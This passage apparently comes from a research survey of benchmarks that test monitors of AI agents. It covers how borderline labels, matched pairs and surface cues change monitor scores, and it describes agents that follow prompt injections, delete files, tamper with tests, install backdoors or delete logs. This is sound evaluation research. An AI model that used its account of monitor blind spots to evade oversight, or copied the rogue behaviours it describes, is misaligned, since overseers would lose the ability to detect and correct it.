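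In AgentDojo-Traj, by contrast, Mou and colleagues labelled a call that served the injection unsafe only if it changed something in the environment, and left out calls that served the injection without changing anything. Every unsafe step in the dataset therefore has an effect, such as a sent email. This probably helps explain why a rule based on a list of 11 action verbs had a recall of .972. The list would probably have missed many calls that only read data on an attacker's behalf, such as fetching recent transactions, if the dataset had included them.

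### Safety scores and capability

A score that ignores failed attempts can make an incapable agent look safe. Wang and colleagues audited four agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. For AgentHarm, they averaged the share of grading criteria the agent met on each harmful task, then subtracted that average from one to get a safety score. AgentHarm's scorer also records refusals, but the safety score does not include them. An agent that tries to order a forged passport and gets stuck immediately can therefore score the same as one that refuses.

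Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models in the main comparison, 0.89, and one of the lowest scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. The safety score does not show whether the model often refused tasks or often failed at them. But weak models did not generally score as safer. In the published table, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is only about 0.1, so incompetence cannot explain most of the differences between models.

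Capability had a clearer link with scores on R-Judge, where the models acted as monitors. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU scores was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity, which on R-Judge measures how often a model labels a near-miss safe. Models with higher MMLU scores were better at catching unsafe records, but not clearly better at recognizing near-misses as safe. F1 could therefore rise between model generations without any improvement on near-misses.

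Small samples can easily mislead here. On the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85.

### ASSEBench under two standards

ASSEBench directly measures how much the treatment of borderline cases matters. Its 1,476 safety records come from runs of earlier agent benchmarks, and experts marked some of them as ambiguous. A record could be ambiguous because the possible harm was minor or speculative, reasonable annotators might disagree, or the log ended before the result was clear. The experts then relabelled only the ambiguous records, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Under the strict standard, a record is labelled unsafe if at least one plausible reading of it involves potential harm. Under the lenient standard, it is labelled safe unless there is clear and direct evidence of significant harm, malicious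 intent or a broken safety rule.

In one example from *AgentAuditor*, a user wants to get around a filter that blocks links to pirated films. The agent refuses to supply links but explains what VPNs and the Tor browser do. The response is unsafe under the strict standard because the explanation could help the user infringe copyright, but safe under the lenient standard because the agent refused the harmful part and described tools with legitimate uses.

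The published counts add up to 835 unsafe records under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one, a difference of 260, or 18% of all records. The difference varies widely by subject. Among the 113 records about controlling devices, the number of unsafe ones falls from 89 to 37. Among the 71 about financial operations, it falls from 47 to 46. The choice of standard therefore matters much more to a developer of a smart-home agent than to a developer of a payments agent.

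| Monitor | F1, strict | F1, lenient | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.25 | 74.93 | 83.47 | 74.12 |
| ShieldAgent | 86.21 | 75.23 | 84.49 | 76.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.82 | 86.90 | 78.18 | 89.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.23 | 82.89 | 74.59 | 88.28 |

The two monitors that score best under the strict standard score worst under the lenient one. The smaller share of unsafe examples under the lenient standard cannot fully explain this reversal. A smaller share tends to lower F1, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 improved under the lenient standard, and the same reversal appears in accuracy.

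The guard model ShieldAgent (ShieldAgent-THU in Mou and colleagues' paper) apparently made the same decisions under both standards, since its scores fit 826 flags under each. Switching from the strict to the lenient labels turned 189 of those flags from hits into false alarms. Hits fell from 716 to 527 and false alarms rose from 110 to 299, which raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 33%.

By contrast, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 rose. When a record's label changes from unsafe to safe, a monitor that had judged it safe gains a correct answer, so the rise suggests that these two models had judged more than half of the relabelled records safe.

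All four monitors are now old, so the table doesn't help in choosing one to use. It does show how the labels affect scores, and they would have a similar effect on any monitors that treat ambiguous records differently. The size of the effect also depends partly on how the builders chose the records. They prioritized ambiguous ones when they reduced their collection to its final size, so ASSEBench probably has more of them than a random sample would.

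Giving the monitor examples of the standard reduces the effect but does not remove it. The AgentAuditor method shows the model three similar labelled records, with reasoning, before it judges a new one. This narrowed the gap between Claude's F1 scores under the two standards from 12.3 points to 8.8, and GPT-4.1's gap from 8.1 to 4.9. Claude still scored higher than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 under the strict standard and lower than both under the lenient one.

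### Controversial steps in TS-Bench

Episodes with a malicious request can include harmless steps towards a harmful goal, which are hard to label. In one example from TS-Bench, Mou and colleagues' benchmark, a user asks an agent to create a fake video of two politicians talking and post it as real. The agent makes a picture, then a video, and then publishes the video. The annotators labelled making the video "controversial" and publishing it "unsafe".

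AgentHarm-Traj has 206 safe steps, 315 controversial ones and 210 unsafe ones. Strict mode counts the controversial steps as unsafe, which makes 525 of the 731 steps unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe, which leaves 210. Some monitors also have a middle rating, which Mou and colleagues treat the same way as the controversial label. These counts follow from the published scores.

| Monitor and mode | Unsafe steps flagged | Safe steps flagged | F1 |
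|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, strict | 509 of 525 | 95 of 206 | 90.16 |
| Llama Guard 3, strict | 427 of 525 | 37 of 206 | 86.35 |
| GPT-4o, strict | 505 of 525 | 161 of 206 | 84.80 |
| GPT-4o, loose | 133 of 210 | 73 of 521 | 63.94 |
| TS-Guard, loose | 163 of 210 | 210 of 521 | 55.92 |
| Llama Guard 3, loose | 179 of 210 | 285 of 521 | 53.11 |

Llama Guard 3 gives only two ratings, so it flagged the same 464 steps in both modes, and any change in its score comes from the labels alone. The 248 flagged steps labeled controversial count as hits in strict mode and false alarms in loose mode, so its F1 is 33 points lower in loose mode.

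TS-Guard scores higher than GPT-4o in strict mode and lower in loose mode, but this reversal is doubtful because TS-Guard's loose score conflicts with another published result. Mou and colleagues also measured how often monitors matched the three-level label exactly, and TS-Guard did so on 79.93% of the AgentHarm-Traj steps. Loose mode merges the three levels into two, so any rating that matches exactly also matches in loose mode. TS-Guard's loose accuracy should therefore be at least 79.93%, but the published figure is 64.84%, which means the two results cannot come from the same ratings.

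AgentDojo-Traj gives stronger evidence of a reversal. It has no controversial steps, so its labels are the same in both modes, and the modes differ only in how they count a monitor's middle rating. Monitors with only two ratings therefore get the same scores in both modes.

| Monitor | Middle rating read as | Unsafe steps flagged | Safe steps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unsafe | 352 of 352 | 540 of 868 | 56.59 |
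| GPT-4o | Safe | 349 of 352 | 181 of 868 | 79.14 |
| TS-Guard | Unsafe | 315 of 352 | 64 of 868 | 86.18 |
| TS-Guard | Safe | 186 of 352 | 7 of 868 | 68.26 |

GPT-4o gave the middle rating to 362 steps, of which 359 were safe. TS-Guard gave it to 186 steps, of which 129 were unsafe. So a step with this rating was probably safe if GPT-4o rated it and probably unsafe if TS-Guard did. These counts agree with both models' published exact-match accuracy, unlike TS-Guard's results on AgentHarm-Traj.

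If each model's middle rating were counted as safe or unsafe, whichever gave that model the higher score, GPT-4o would score 79.14 and TS-Guard would stay ahead at 86.18. But the scorer would have to make that choice using other data, because making it after seeing the test labels amounts to tuning a threshold on the test set.

### Dropping the borderline cases

Some researchers leave disputed cases out of their tests. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a guard model that can check both single calls and completed episodes. They tested it on 416 steps from AgentHarm-Traj after excluding the 315 controversial ones.

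It is reasonable to exclude steps when experts can't agree on their labels, because a monitor's disagreement with such a label is not clearly an error. But the excluded steps are 43% of the dataset, and they are the ones that require a monitor to connect an innocent-looking action with a harmful purpose. The remaining steps mostly contrast calls to openly harmful tools with calls made for benign requests.

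Removing the controversial steps also changes the ranking. Llama Guard 3, which was built to moderate conversations, scored below TS-Guard in both of Mou and colleagues' modes but above it in Zheng and colleagues' test, with an F1 of 82.3 against 76.4. The two papers ran the monitors separately, so the exclusion may not account for all of the change. For Llama Guard 3, the runs agree well, since the earlier counts give an F1 of 84.0 once the controversial steps are removed.

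For monitors with a middle rating, Zheng and colleagues tried counting that rating as safe and as unsafe, and reported whichever scored better. This favours StepGuard's competitors, since StepGuard answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

Borderline situations still caused many of StepGuard's errors on the remaining examples. Zheng and colleagues sorted 307 false alarms from five benchmark datasets by their main cause. In 79, the agent had handled a suspicious situation safely, and in 64, the monitor had flagged poor work, such as inefficient planning, as a safety risk. Of 268 misses, 47 involved a risk that developed over several steps.

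A benchmark builder who excludes controversial steps could still publish how often each monitor flags them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 248 of the 315 controversial steps, or 79%. This rate can be calculated without deciding who is right about the steps, and developers can use it to see how often the monitor would interrupt such work.

### When the agent leaves something undone

An agent can make an episode unsafe by failing to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "obligation" for a safety-critical action that the agent was required to take and did not. In one example, an agent had to add a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a backup management program. It changed the code, passed the functional tests and stopped. But it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so a login cookie kept working after it should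 have expired.

Feng and colleagues looked for such omissions in SusVibes, a set of real programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. They included only runs whose code worked, because the benchmark cannot test the security of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol then read each run that failed the security tests and attributed the failure to a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both. The last column below is the first minus the second.

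| Agent's model | Failed security tests | Forbidden action | Unfulfilled obligation | Failed with no forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% | 42.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% | 50.8% |

If a benchmark builder labelled the GLM-5.3 runs only by whether the agent did something forbidden, 70% of them would be labelled safe. Nearly three quarters of those safe-labelled runs would have failed a security test. A monitor that correctly flagged the missing session check would then be scored as raising a false alarm.

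The split between the two causes is less certain than the failure rates because it depends on how one model classified each run. The categories also overlap. Someone could describe the Rdiffweb run as failing to add a check or as installing an insecure login system, and the second description would make it a forbidden action.

Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench to test monitors on omissions. It contains 240 real runs by coding agents, half of them with at least one unfulfilled obligation, and a monitor has to list what the agent left undone. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the unfulfilled obligations, and none of the 14 gave the exact list more than 10% of the time. ObligationGuard, a guard model trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, found 57.52% and gave the exact list 21.67% of the time. The share of obligations found doesn't show how many unsafe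 runs a monitor would flag, because a model that found one omission out of three would still have reason to flag the run.

Two experienced software engineers agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences, so the correct answers were not always obvious to people either. They discarded the cases that remained ambiguous, which means this benchmark also leaves out some borderline cases.

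Omissions also fit poorly into benchmarks that label individual calls. No single call can be labeled as the one that omitted the session check, because the agent could still add the check until it stops. A monitor that evaluates each call could flag the omission only when the agent tried to finish.

### Two standards or one policy

*AgentAuditor* reports a strict and a lenient score, which shows how much a result depends on the borderline cases. The two scores are not upper and lower limits, so they do not show how the monitor would do under a third policy. ShieldAgent made 158 errors on the records whose labels were the same under both standards. If a third policy's labels matched ShieldAgent's verdicts on all of the other 260 records, ShieldAgent's accuracy would be 89.3%, and if they matched on none, it would be 71.7%. The published figures of 84.5% and 76.5% are well inside that range.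 A vendor can also choose to advertise the better of the two scores.

Fixing one policy before the test removes that choice. The builder can also give the policy to every monitor, and then a wrong answer is more likely to be a mistake than a difference of opinion. However, the result applies mainly to developers with a similar policy. For example, a bank's security team would want to hear about a fraudulent transfer that the bank declined, but a developer who only wants to count losses might not.

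For ranking monitors, it seems better to set the policy first, then check whether the ranking holds under a second standard. This takes little extra work if annotators record, along with their verdict, whether the agent attempted the harmful act, how far it got, what stopped it and what it left undone. They would then record the declined transfer as "sent, declined by the bank". A builder who follows the rule in *AgentAuditor* could count it as unsafe, and one who labels by outcome could count it as safe, without annotating the episode again.

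## Matched pairs in which only the deciding fact changes

A fixed policy determines the labels, but a monitor can still assign the right label based on the wrong evidence. Matched pairs are one way to check for this, because a cue that appears in both members of a pair cannot help a monitor tell them apart.

### A cue that both members share

The two examples in the invoice pair contain the same payment call and differ only in the user's request. The rule that flags every payment call gives both a score of 1. A rule based on the tool's name, the amount or the invoice text would also score them equally, because these are the same in both.

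Jiao and Anderson measure performance on pairs with rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe member gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. For n pairs, where g is the monitor's score, eᵢ⁺ the unsafe member of pair i and eᵢ⁻ the safe one,

R = (1/n) × [number of pairs with g(eᵢ⁺) > g(eᵢ⁻) + ½ × number of pairs with g(eᵢ⁺) = g(eᵢ⁻)]

The payment rule gives both members of the invoice pair the same score, so R = 0.5. It would do the same on every other pair of this kind, so its rank accuracy over any number of them would be 0.5, the same as for guessing. If the safe member were an ordinary review without a payment, the rule would score the unsafe member higher, and R would be 1. A rank accuracy below 0.5 means the monitor tends to give the safe member the higher score.

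For a monitor that only flags or passes, rank accuracy follows from the ordinary rates. If r is its recall on the pairs and F its false-alarm rate on them, then

R = ½ + (r − F)/2

which is its balanced accuracy. With graded scores, the two measures can differ. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor scores one pair 0.9 (unsafe) and 0.8 (safe), and another pair 0.3 and 0.2. Its rank accuracy is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, it flags both members of the first pair and neither member of the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A high rank accuracy shows that the monitor responds to the deciding fact, but a developer still needs a threshold that works across different episodes.

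The idea comes from research on language datasets. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders make small changes to their own test examples, usually enough to change the correct label, and test models on the resulting groups, which they called contrast sets. A model that has learned to treat "no" as a sign that a sentence is false would do badly on a contrast set in which both true and false sentences contain the word. Demirkiran and Ernstberger draw on this work in their audit.

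### How TraceSafe alters one step

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made their unsafe episodes by editing safe ones. They started with multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly. They had five language models attempt the tasks and kept only the runs that were completely accurate.

A function then checked, for each step of each episode and each of 12 kinds of risk, whether an edit of that kind would make sense there. For example, an edit that leaks an API key must use a tool that doesn't need a key, because otherwise the label would be debatable. Where an edit fitted, a second function made it and cut the episode off there. A language model sometimes wrote the inserted text, such as a plausible but wrong tool name, but fixed code did the inserting, replacing or deleting. The builders therefore know which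 step is unsafe without asking a model to judge it. The final set has 90 episodes for each kind of risk. The kinds fall into four groups: prompt injection, leaks of private data, hallucination (such as invented tool names) and inconsistent tool interfaces.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and seven guard models. The table shows some of their results. For every row except the last, they asked the model whether the episode was safe or unsafe, without defining the risks.

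| Monitor | Unsafe episodes flagged | Benign episodes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 14% | 2% | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 35% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 61% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88% | 86% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-14B, choosing among five classes | 83%, in the right class | 16% | 0.84 |

The first column is the average of the 12 published rates for unsafe episodes. In most rows, the paper's own average appears to include the benign rate as a thirteenth value. For Gemini 3 Flash, the published figure is 70.43%, the mean of all 13 rates, while the mean of the 12 unsafe rates is 73.06%. Leaving out the benign rate changes the balanced accuracies by up to about three points. Judging from the percentages, the benign class also appears to have only about 90 episodes, so each false-alarm rate could be off by as much as 10 points.

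When asked the plain question, the monitors differ mainly in how readily they flag anything. Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of a user's personal details and about a third of the leaked API keys, but no more than about 6% of any other kind. The general-purpose models other than gpt-oss-120b flagged most of the benign episodes along with the unsafe ones.

Qwen3-14B improved a lot when it had to choose between "benign" and the four groups of risk. Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed categories help monitors, but most of the evidence comes from the Qwen3 family. The four Qwen3 models rose to between about 0.75 and 0.84, while Gemini 3 Flash gained less than two points and gpt-oss-120b lost 11.

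The TraceSafe paper also compares scores on its benchmark with scores on other tests. The correlation was about 0.8 with a test of whether models describe structured data faithfully, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules. The paper interprets this as evidence that monitors are limited mainly by their ability to read structured data. But many of the benchmark's edits change the structure of a tool call or its description, so a monitor that reads structure badly was bound to score badly. The result may not hold for pairs like the two invoices, where the deciding fact is a few words of plain English.

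### Identical messages and a different tool description

Most of TraceSafe's edits change what the agent did or read, but Jiao and Anderson wanted pairs in which neither differs. Four of the 12 kinds of edit change only a tool's schema, which lists the tool's inputs and what they mean. Two of these add text, such as an injected instruction, that a monitor could recognise without other context. Jiao and Anderson used all 90 pairs from each of the other two kinds, which only remove information.

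In each of these 180 pairs, the two members have byte-identical messages and final tool calls. In the login tool pair, for example, both members have eight messages and 32 tool schemas, and only the login tool's schema differs. Its fields are named only "u" and "p" in the unsafe member, but "username" and "password" in the safe one, each with a description.

Jiao and Anderson then scored each episode with three guard models (Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and AgentDoG), based on how much more strongly each model favored "unsafe" over "safe". This score reflects small changes that would not alter the label. All three models had a rank accuracy at or below chance. Random guessing on 180 pairs would give a rank accuracy between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of tries.

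A comparison set of 258 pairs came from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations between agents and users. Both conversations in a pair share the scenario, the tools and the simulated user, but the agent produces harmful content in only one. All three guard models scored above 0.7 on these pairs.

The HAICOSYSTEM and TraceSafe results are only loosely comparable, because the HAICOSYSTEM pairs differ in much more than one fact. The two members of a pair are about equally long, but their median word overlap is only 0.59. When one agent explains how to arm a drone and the other refuses, a guard model could rank them correctly by recognising the refusal. Some of the difference between 0.7 and 0.5 may therefore come from cues that the stricter TraceSafe pairs lack.

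Chen and colleagues' results show the same weakness in general-purpose models. Without definitions, GPT-5 mini flagged 84% and 80% of the episodes with these two kinds of edit, and 83% of the benign ones. If the matched safe members were flagged at the same rate as the benign sample, the formula for flags would give a rank accuracy of about 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.87 for Qwen3-14B with the five classes. So at least one model's answers can reflect the difference when the question names the relevant kind of risk. The guard models in Jiao and Anderson's test used their own standard prompts, and two of the three were built to moderate content, so little in their prompts or design would lead them to treat a poorly described input as a hazard.

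It is also doubtful that these calls are dangerous. The agent could see the full schema when it chose its inputs, and Chen and colleagues had kept only runs that executed correctly. The edit came afterwards and did not change the call. Jiao and Anderson note that nobody reran the edited episodes, so the label marks a hazard that TraceSafe specifies, not an observed failure. A guard model that gives both members of a pair the same score might be right under a policy that labels episodes by what the agent did.

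The 180 pairs therefore show that the guard models' answers barely depend on the schema of the called tool. They are weaker evidence about unsafe tool use in general. Jiao and Anderson introduce unsafe tool use with the example of the unauthorised payment, but none of these pairs varies what the user authorised.

### Reading the difference inside the model

A guard model might register the altered schema internally without using it in its answer. To look for this, Jiao and Anderson recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of each episode, separately for each layer of the network. They subtracted the safe member's activations from the unsafe member's and added up these differences over many pairs. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction v:

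v = Σ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / ‖Σ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)‖

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two members of pair i. An episode's score is v · h, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction. They calculated v from four fifths of the pairs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every pair had been in the test.

This readout reached a rank accuracy of 0.94 inside the guard models and 0.98 inside the general-purpose models. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer, from which the model produces its answer.

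The readout might only have detected that some schema in the episode had lost its descriptions. To control for this, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, choosing one with a similar schema length and position in the list. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, were as follows.

| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Called tool edited, against the original | 0.981 |
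| Uncalled tool edited, against the original | 0.544 |
| Called tool edited, against uncalled tool edited | 0.956 |

The control is convincing evidence that the model's activations connect the edit to the tool the agent used, because a simple detector of missing descriptions could not have produced the last row.

It is less clear that the direction represents danger. Jiao and Anderson calculated it from 144 pairs with the same two kinds of edit as the 36 test pairs, so it may instead represent that the called tool has a poor description. This also gave the direction an advantage over the guard models' answers, since the guard models were not adjusted to these edits. On the harmful-content pairs, the equivalent readout in Qwen3-4B reached only 0.733, roughly in the range of the guard models' own answers. That score would probably be higher if the activations represented in general which episodes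 are dangerous.

The directions for harmful content and harmful tool use are nearly at right angles in the two general-purpose models tested, and each direction ranks the other kind of pair less accurately than its own. Jiao and Anderson checked whether this was only because the pairs came from different benchmarks. Within ATBench, after they removed what all unsafe episodes had in common, readouts for each kind of harm had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Removing the shared part probably pushed the AUCs on the other kind below 0.5, since what remains is largely the contrast between the two kinds. Still, a monitor that does well on pairs about harmful content may do badly on pairs about tool use, so a benchmark needs both.

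A monitor can also have a rank accuracy of 0.98 and still get many labels wrong. Jiao and Anderson's probe had a macro-F1 of 77.5% when it used one threshold to classify all 12 kinds of TraceSafe episode, and its scores fell sharply on benchmarks left out of its training.

### Pairs that already exist in the data

Benchmark builders can sometimes find matched pairs in existing data, without editing any examples. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in AgentHarm-Traj in which every step makes the same tool call but the labels differ. These groups contain 69 steps from 39 interactions.

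If each group counts as one pair, TS-Guard's 11 correct orderings and five ties give it a rank accuracy of (11 + 2.5)/16 = 0.84. A monitor that read only the call would get 0.5. If the groups were fully independent, all 11 untied groups would be ordered the same way by chance about once in a thousand tries, but some groups share interactions. The six general-purpose monitors with recorded scores also gave the unsafe steps higher scores on average.

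In natural pairs, however, only the call is held constant, and the request and earlier steps can differ in many ways. The labels in AgentHarm-Traj follow the request, so a monitor could tell the safe steps from the unsafe ones by the request's tone. For this reason, Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not claim that TS-Guard was judging whether the call was authorised. A good ranking also does not mean few false alarms, since TS-Guard flagged 46% of the safe steps in this dataset.

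A builder can also create pairs by giving a finished episode a different request. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) did this to check a monitor that estimates whether an agent is still doing its assigned task. Each episode stayed fixed while its task was swapped for another harmless one. The monitor's scores rose after the swap and separated swapped from original episodes with an AUC between 0.96 and 1.00 on three sets of tasks. No cue in the agent's actions could have helped, because the actions were identical. However, swapping whole tasks creates mismatches that are easy to catch, such as an agent editing a spreadsheet when the user asked about a hospital record, and does not test harder distinctions, such as "review" versus "review and pay".

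### Pairs matched by task

Many paired benchmarks keep the task the same within each pair and let the agent's actions differ. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) pairs 639 clean coding episodes with 639 episodes on the same tasks in which the agent goes rogue, for example by deleting files outside its task or tampering with tests. This removes cues in the task description but leaves cues in the actions. A third of the rogue episodes are "obvious" by design, meaning that a keyword is enough to identify them, such as "rm -rf", a command that deletes whole directories.

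If the two classes are equal in size, a detector's published accuracy and F1 determine what share of each class it flagged. StepShield's main results almost certainly come from its 1,278 paired episodes, where the classes are equal. One detector has an accuracy and F1 of 0.63 in the main results, and a second table, calculated on the pairs, gives it the same accuracy. StepShield also has a test set of 7,935 episodes, but only 639 of them are rogue. An accuracy of 0.63 on that set would mean about 2,900 errors, which would limit F1 to about 0.30.

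| Detector | Rogue episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged | Rank accuracy of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard (keywords and patterns) | 31% | 19% | 0.56 |
| ConstraintGuard (explicit rules) | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| LLMJudge (GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt) | 63% | 37% | 0.63 |
| HybridGuard (the rules first, then the model) | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

ConstraintGuard flags rogue and clean episodes equally often, so its alarms don't help identify the rogue episode in a pair. StaticGuard scores slightly above chance because of keywords that closer matching would have removed.

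The clean partners also help in interpreting StepShield's main measure, the early intervention rate, which is the share of rogue episodes that a detector flags at or before the first rogue step. Felicia and colleagues' key finding is that LLMJudge's rate of 0.59 is more than twice StaticGuard's 0.26. But the measure counts a flag raised before the agent has done anything wrong as a success, so a detector that flagged the first step of every episode would have a perfect rate. LLMJudge flags 37% of clean episodes, so some of its early interventions are probably false alarms in rogue episodes. Reporting how often it flags the clean partner by the same step would show how many. HybridGuard's rate is not usable because the paper gives it as 0.41 in one place and puts its confidence interval at 0.60 to 0.66 in another.

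Another dataset from He and colleagues matches its episodes more closely. It has 108 pairs of episodes on operating system tasks. Both episodes in a pair have the same task and the same first steps, but one then departs from the task to install a backdoor, steal data, keep lasting access or delete logs. Each class has 531 steps in total, so total length can't distinguish them. A score for how complicated each command looks on the surface had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. In the LinuxArena sample, by contrast, command length alone had an AUC of 0.910.

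They tried nine ways of scoring single steps, using three models, and the best had an AUC of 0.735. From this they argue that step-by-step checks cannot recover whether an agent is still on its task. The way they labelled the steps undermines this argument. Every step of a departing episode counted as unsafe, including the early steps that it shares with its partner. Let s be the share of its steps that come before the split. A monitor that gave a high score to every step after the split and the same low score to all other steps would be right about everything, but the early "unsafe" steps would tie with the safe ones. Its AUC would be

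(1 − s) × 1 + s × ½ = 1 − s/2

If half of the steps come before the split, that is 0.75, barely above the best published result of 0.735. He and colleagues call this labelling deliberately stringent, but it makes the published result nearly impossible to interpret without knowing what share of the steps come before the split. Rescoring only the steps after the split would solve this problem.

Whole episodes do not have this problem. When a language model rated how far each step departed from the agent's role, goal and evidence, a score based on the highest ratings separated safe from unsafe episodes with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. Using only departure from the role gave 0.92 to 0.98. These scores are good, but the actions in each pair differ greatly after the split, and an agent that starts deleting logs is easier to recognise as unsafe than one that makes a plausible payment without permission.

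### AURA-Eval and the safe way to comply

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs to test agents instead of monitors. The deciding fact is whether there is an action that would both carry out the user's request and avoid the risk. In one member of each pair there is, so the agent can comply safely. In the other there isn't, so the agent has to warn, ask, refuse or suggest something else. In one scenario, the user asks for a computer to be shut down at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in one version and a program that monitors intensive-care patients in the other.

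The 1,249 test items come from the 157 R-Judge records that involve accidents. Each item stops at a decision, and the agent writes the next thought and action. A panel of language models then judges whether the action is safe.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4% to 7.4% | 26.8% to 40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0% to 21.5% | 57.9% to 82.6% |

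Testing only one of these conditions would have been misleading. An agent that always obeyed could look fairly safe when there is a safe way to do the task, but would be unsafe every time when there isn't. An agent that always refused could look safe in both conditions, which is why Shang and colleagues record refusals separately. In another set of edits, they removed the chance for someone to review the action before it took effect. The agent then acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases it had originally handled safely.

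These results do not measure monitors, because each agent wrote its own next action, so the two members of a pair could contain different actions. To test a monitor, a builder could end both members with the same action, such as scheduling the shutdown, and compare the scores. The pairs would then be like the two invoices, except that the deciding fact would be in what the agent had seen instead of what the user had authorised.

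### When the edit gives the label away

If builders always make unsafe episodes by editing safe ones, any sign of editing predicts the unsafe label. Chen and colleagues observe that some of the risks models were best at detecting leave structural traces, such as a call that doesn't match its schema. A program could detect that mismatch without evaluating whether it matters.

Editing the request has the same drawback, since it removes cues from the call but can add one to the request. If the request contains the words "and pay" in every safe invoice episode and in no unsafe one, a search for those words has a rank accuracy of 1.

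One remedy is to make the same change in cases where it does not affect safety, as Jiao and Anderson did with the uncalled tools. Another is to vary two facts independently so that neither alone predicts the label. In this invented example, the user asks the agent to pay one of two vendors, and the agent pays one of them.

| | Agent pays vendor A | Agent pays vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| User asks to pay vendor A | Safe | Unsafe |
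| User asks to pay vendor B | Unsafe | Safe |

Each request appears once with each label, and so does each call. A monitor might score the request and the call separately and add the two scores. It would then rank the episodes in the first row correctly only if it scored a payment to B higher than a payment to A, and those in the second row only if it scored a payment to A higher. It would therefore get one row right and the other wrong, or tie on both, so its rank accuracy would be 0.5. The same is true of the columns. A monitor has to compare the request with the call to beat chance.

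Builders can also check directly for traces of the editing by training a simple classifier on the edited part alone, much as Gururangan and colleagues trained theirs without the captions. If the classifier predicts the labels of new pairs, the edit has left a cue.

### Checking the labels and the writers

An edit can also fail to make an episode unsafe, as may have happened with TraceSafe's schemas. If the environment can still run, the most direct check is to run both members of the pair and see whether only one does harm. This works for a wrong currency or a deleted file, but not for the unauthorised payment, which goes through without error in both members. People have to judge whether the user had allowed it.

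*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run such a check. Its benchmark tests whether a model can choose the better of two agent episodes. A panel of language models scored the episodes, then a separate pass compared the two episodes in each pair directly, and the builders kept only the pairs on which both methods agreed. Two people then independently chose the better episode in each of 291 sampled pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.86 for pairs about refusing unsafe requests and 0.71 for pairs about complex planning. A builder of monitor tests could do the same with annotators who don't know which episode was edited.

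He and colleagues' pairs are also limited because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, generated both members of each pair. This removes differences of style within a pair, but all 108 unsafe episodes show how that model departs from a task when told to, and another agent might do it in other ways. TraceSafe has safe episodes from five models, but the same fixed code made every edit.

Wang, Hu and colleagues drew 70% of their episodes from ordinary runs by several models and the rest from edits and rule-based changes. They also used different models to write and judge the episodes, and balanced the pairs for length. The best check would be a group holdout by writer, which means training a monitor on pairs from some models and testing it on pairs from another. If its rank accuracy drops, it had partly learned the writers' style.

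None of these checks can show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm in use. Half the episodes in a set of pairs are unsafe, and the safe ones are included because they resemble the unsafe ones. A monitor with a rank accuracy of 0.9 could raise one false alarm a month or a hundred a day, depending on the threshold and on what the agent usually does. Builders who publish pairs can estimate the false alarm rate by scoring a separate sample of ordinary episodes at the same threshold and reporting the result on its own. StepShield's test set includes 6,657 ordinary episodes, but its published accuracy and F1 do not use them.

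## Changing a surface cue while the correct label stays the same

Researchers can reverse the matched-pair test by changing a surface cue and keeping the fact that decides the label. In the invoice case, they could rename the payment tool from "send_money" to "transfer_money" and change nothing else. The new name doesn't affect whether the payment is authorised, so a monitor that judges authorisation should give the same answer.

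### Three questions about a cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built their audit around three questions, and a "yes" to each supports a different conclusion.

| Question | How to answer it | What a "yes" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cue predict the labels? | Score a crude rule that reads only the cue | A monitor could do well on this benchmark by using the cue |
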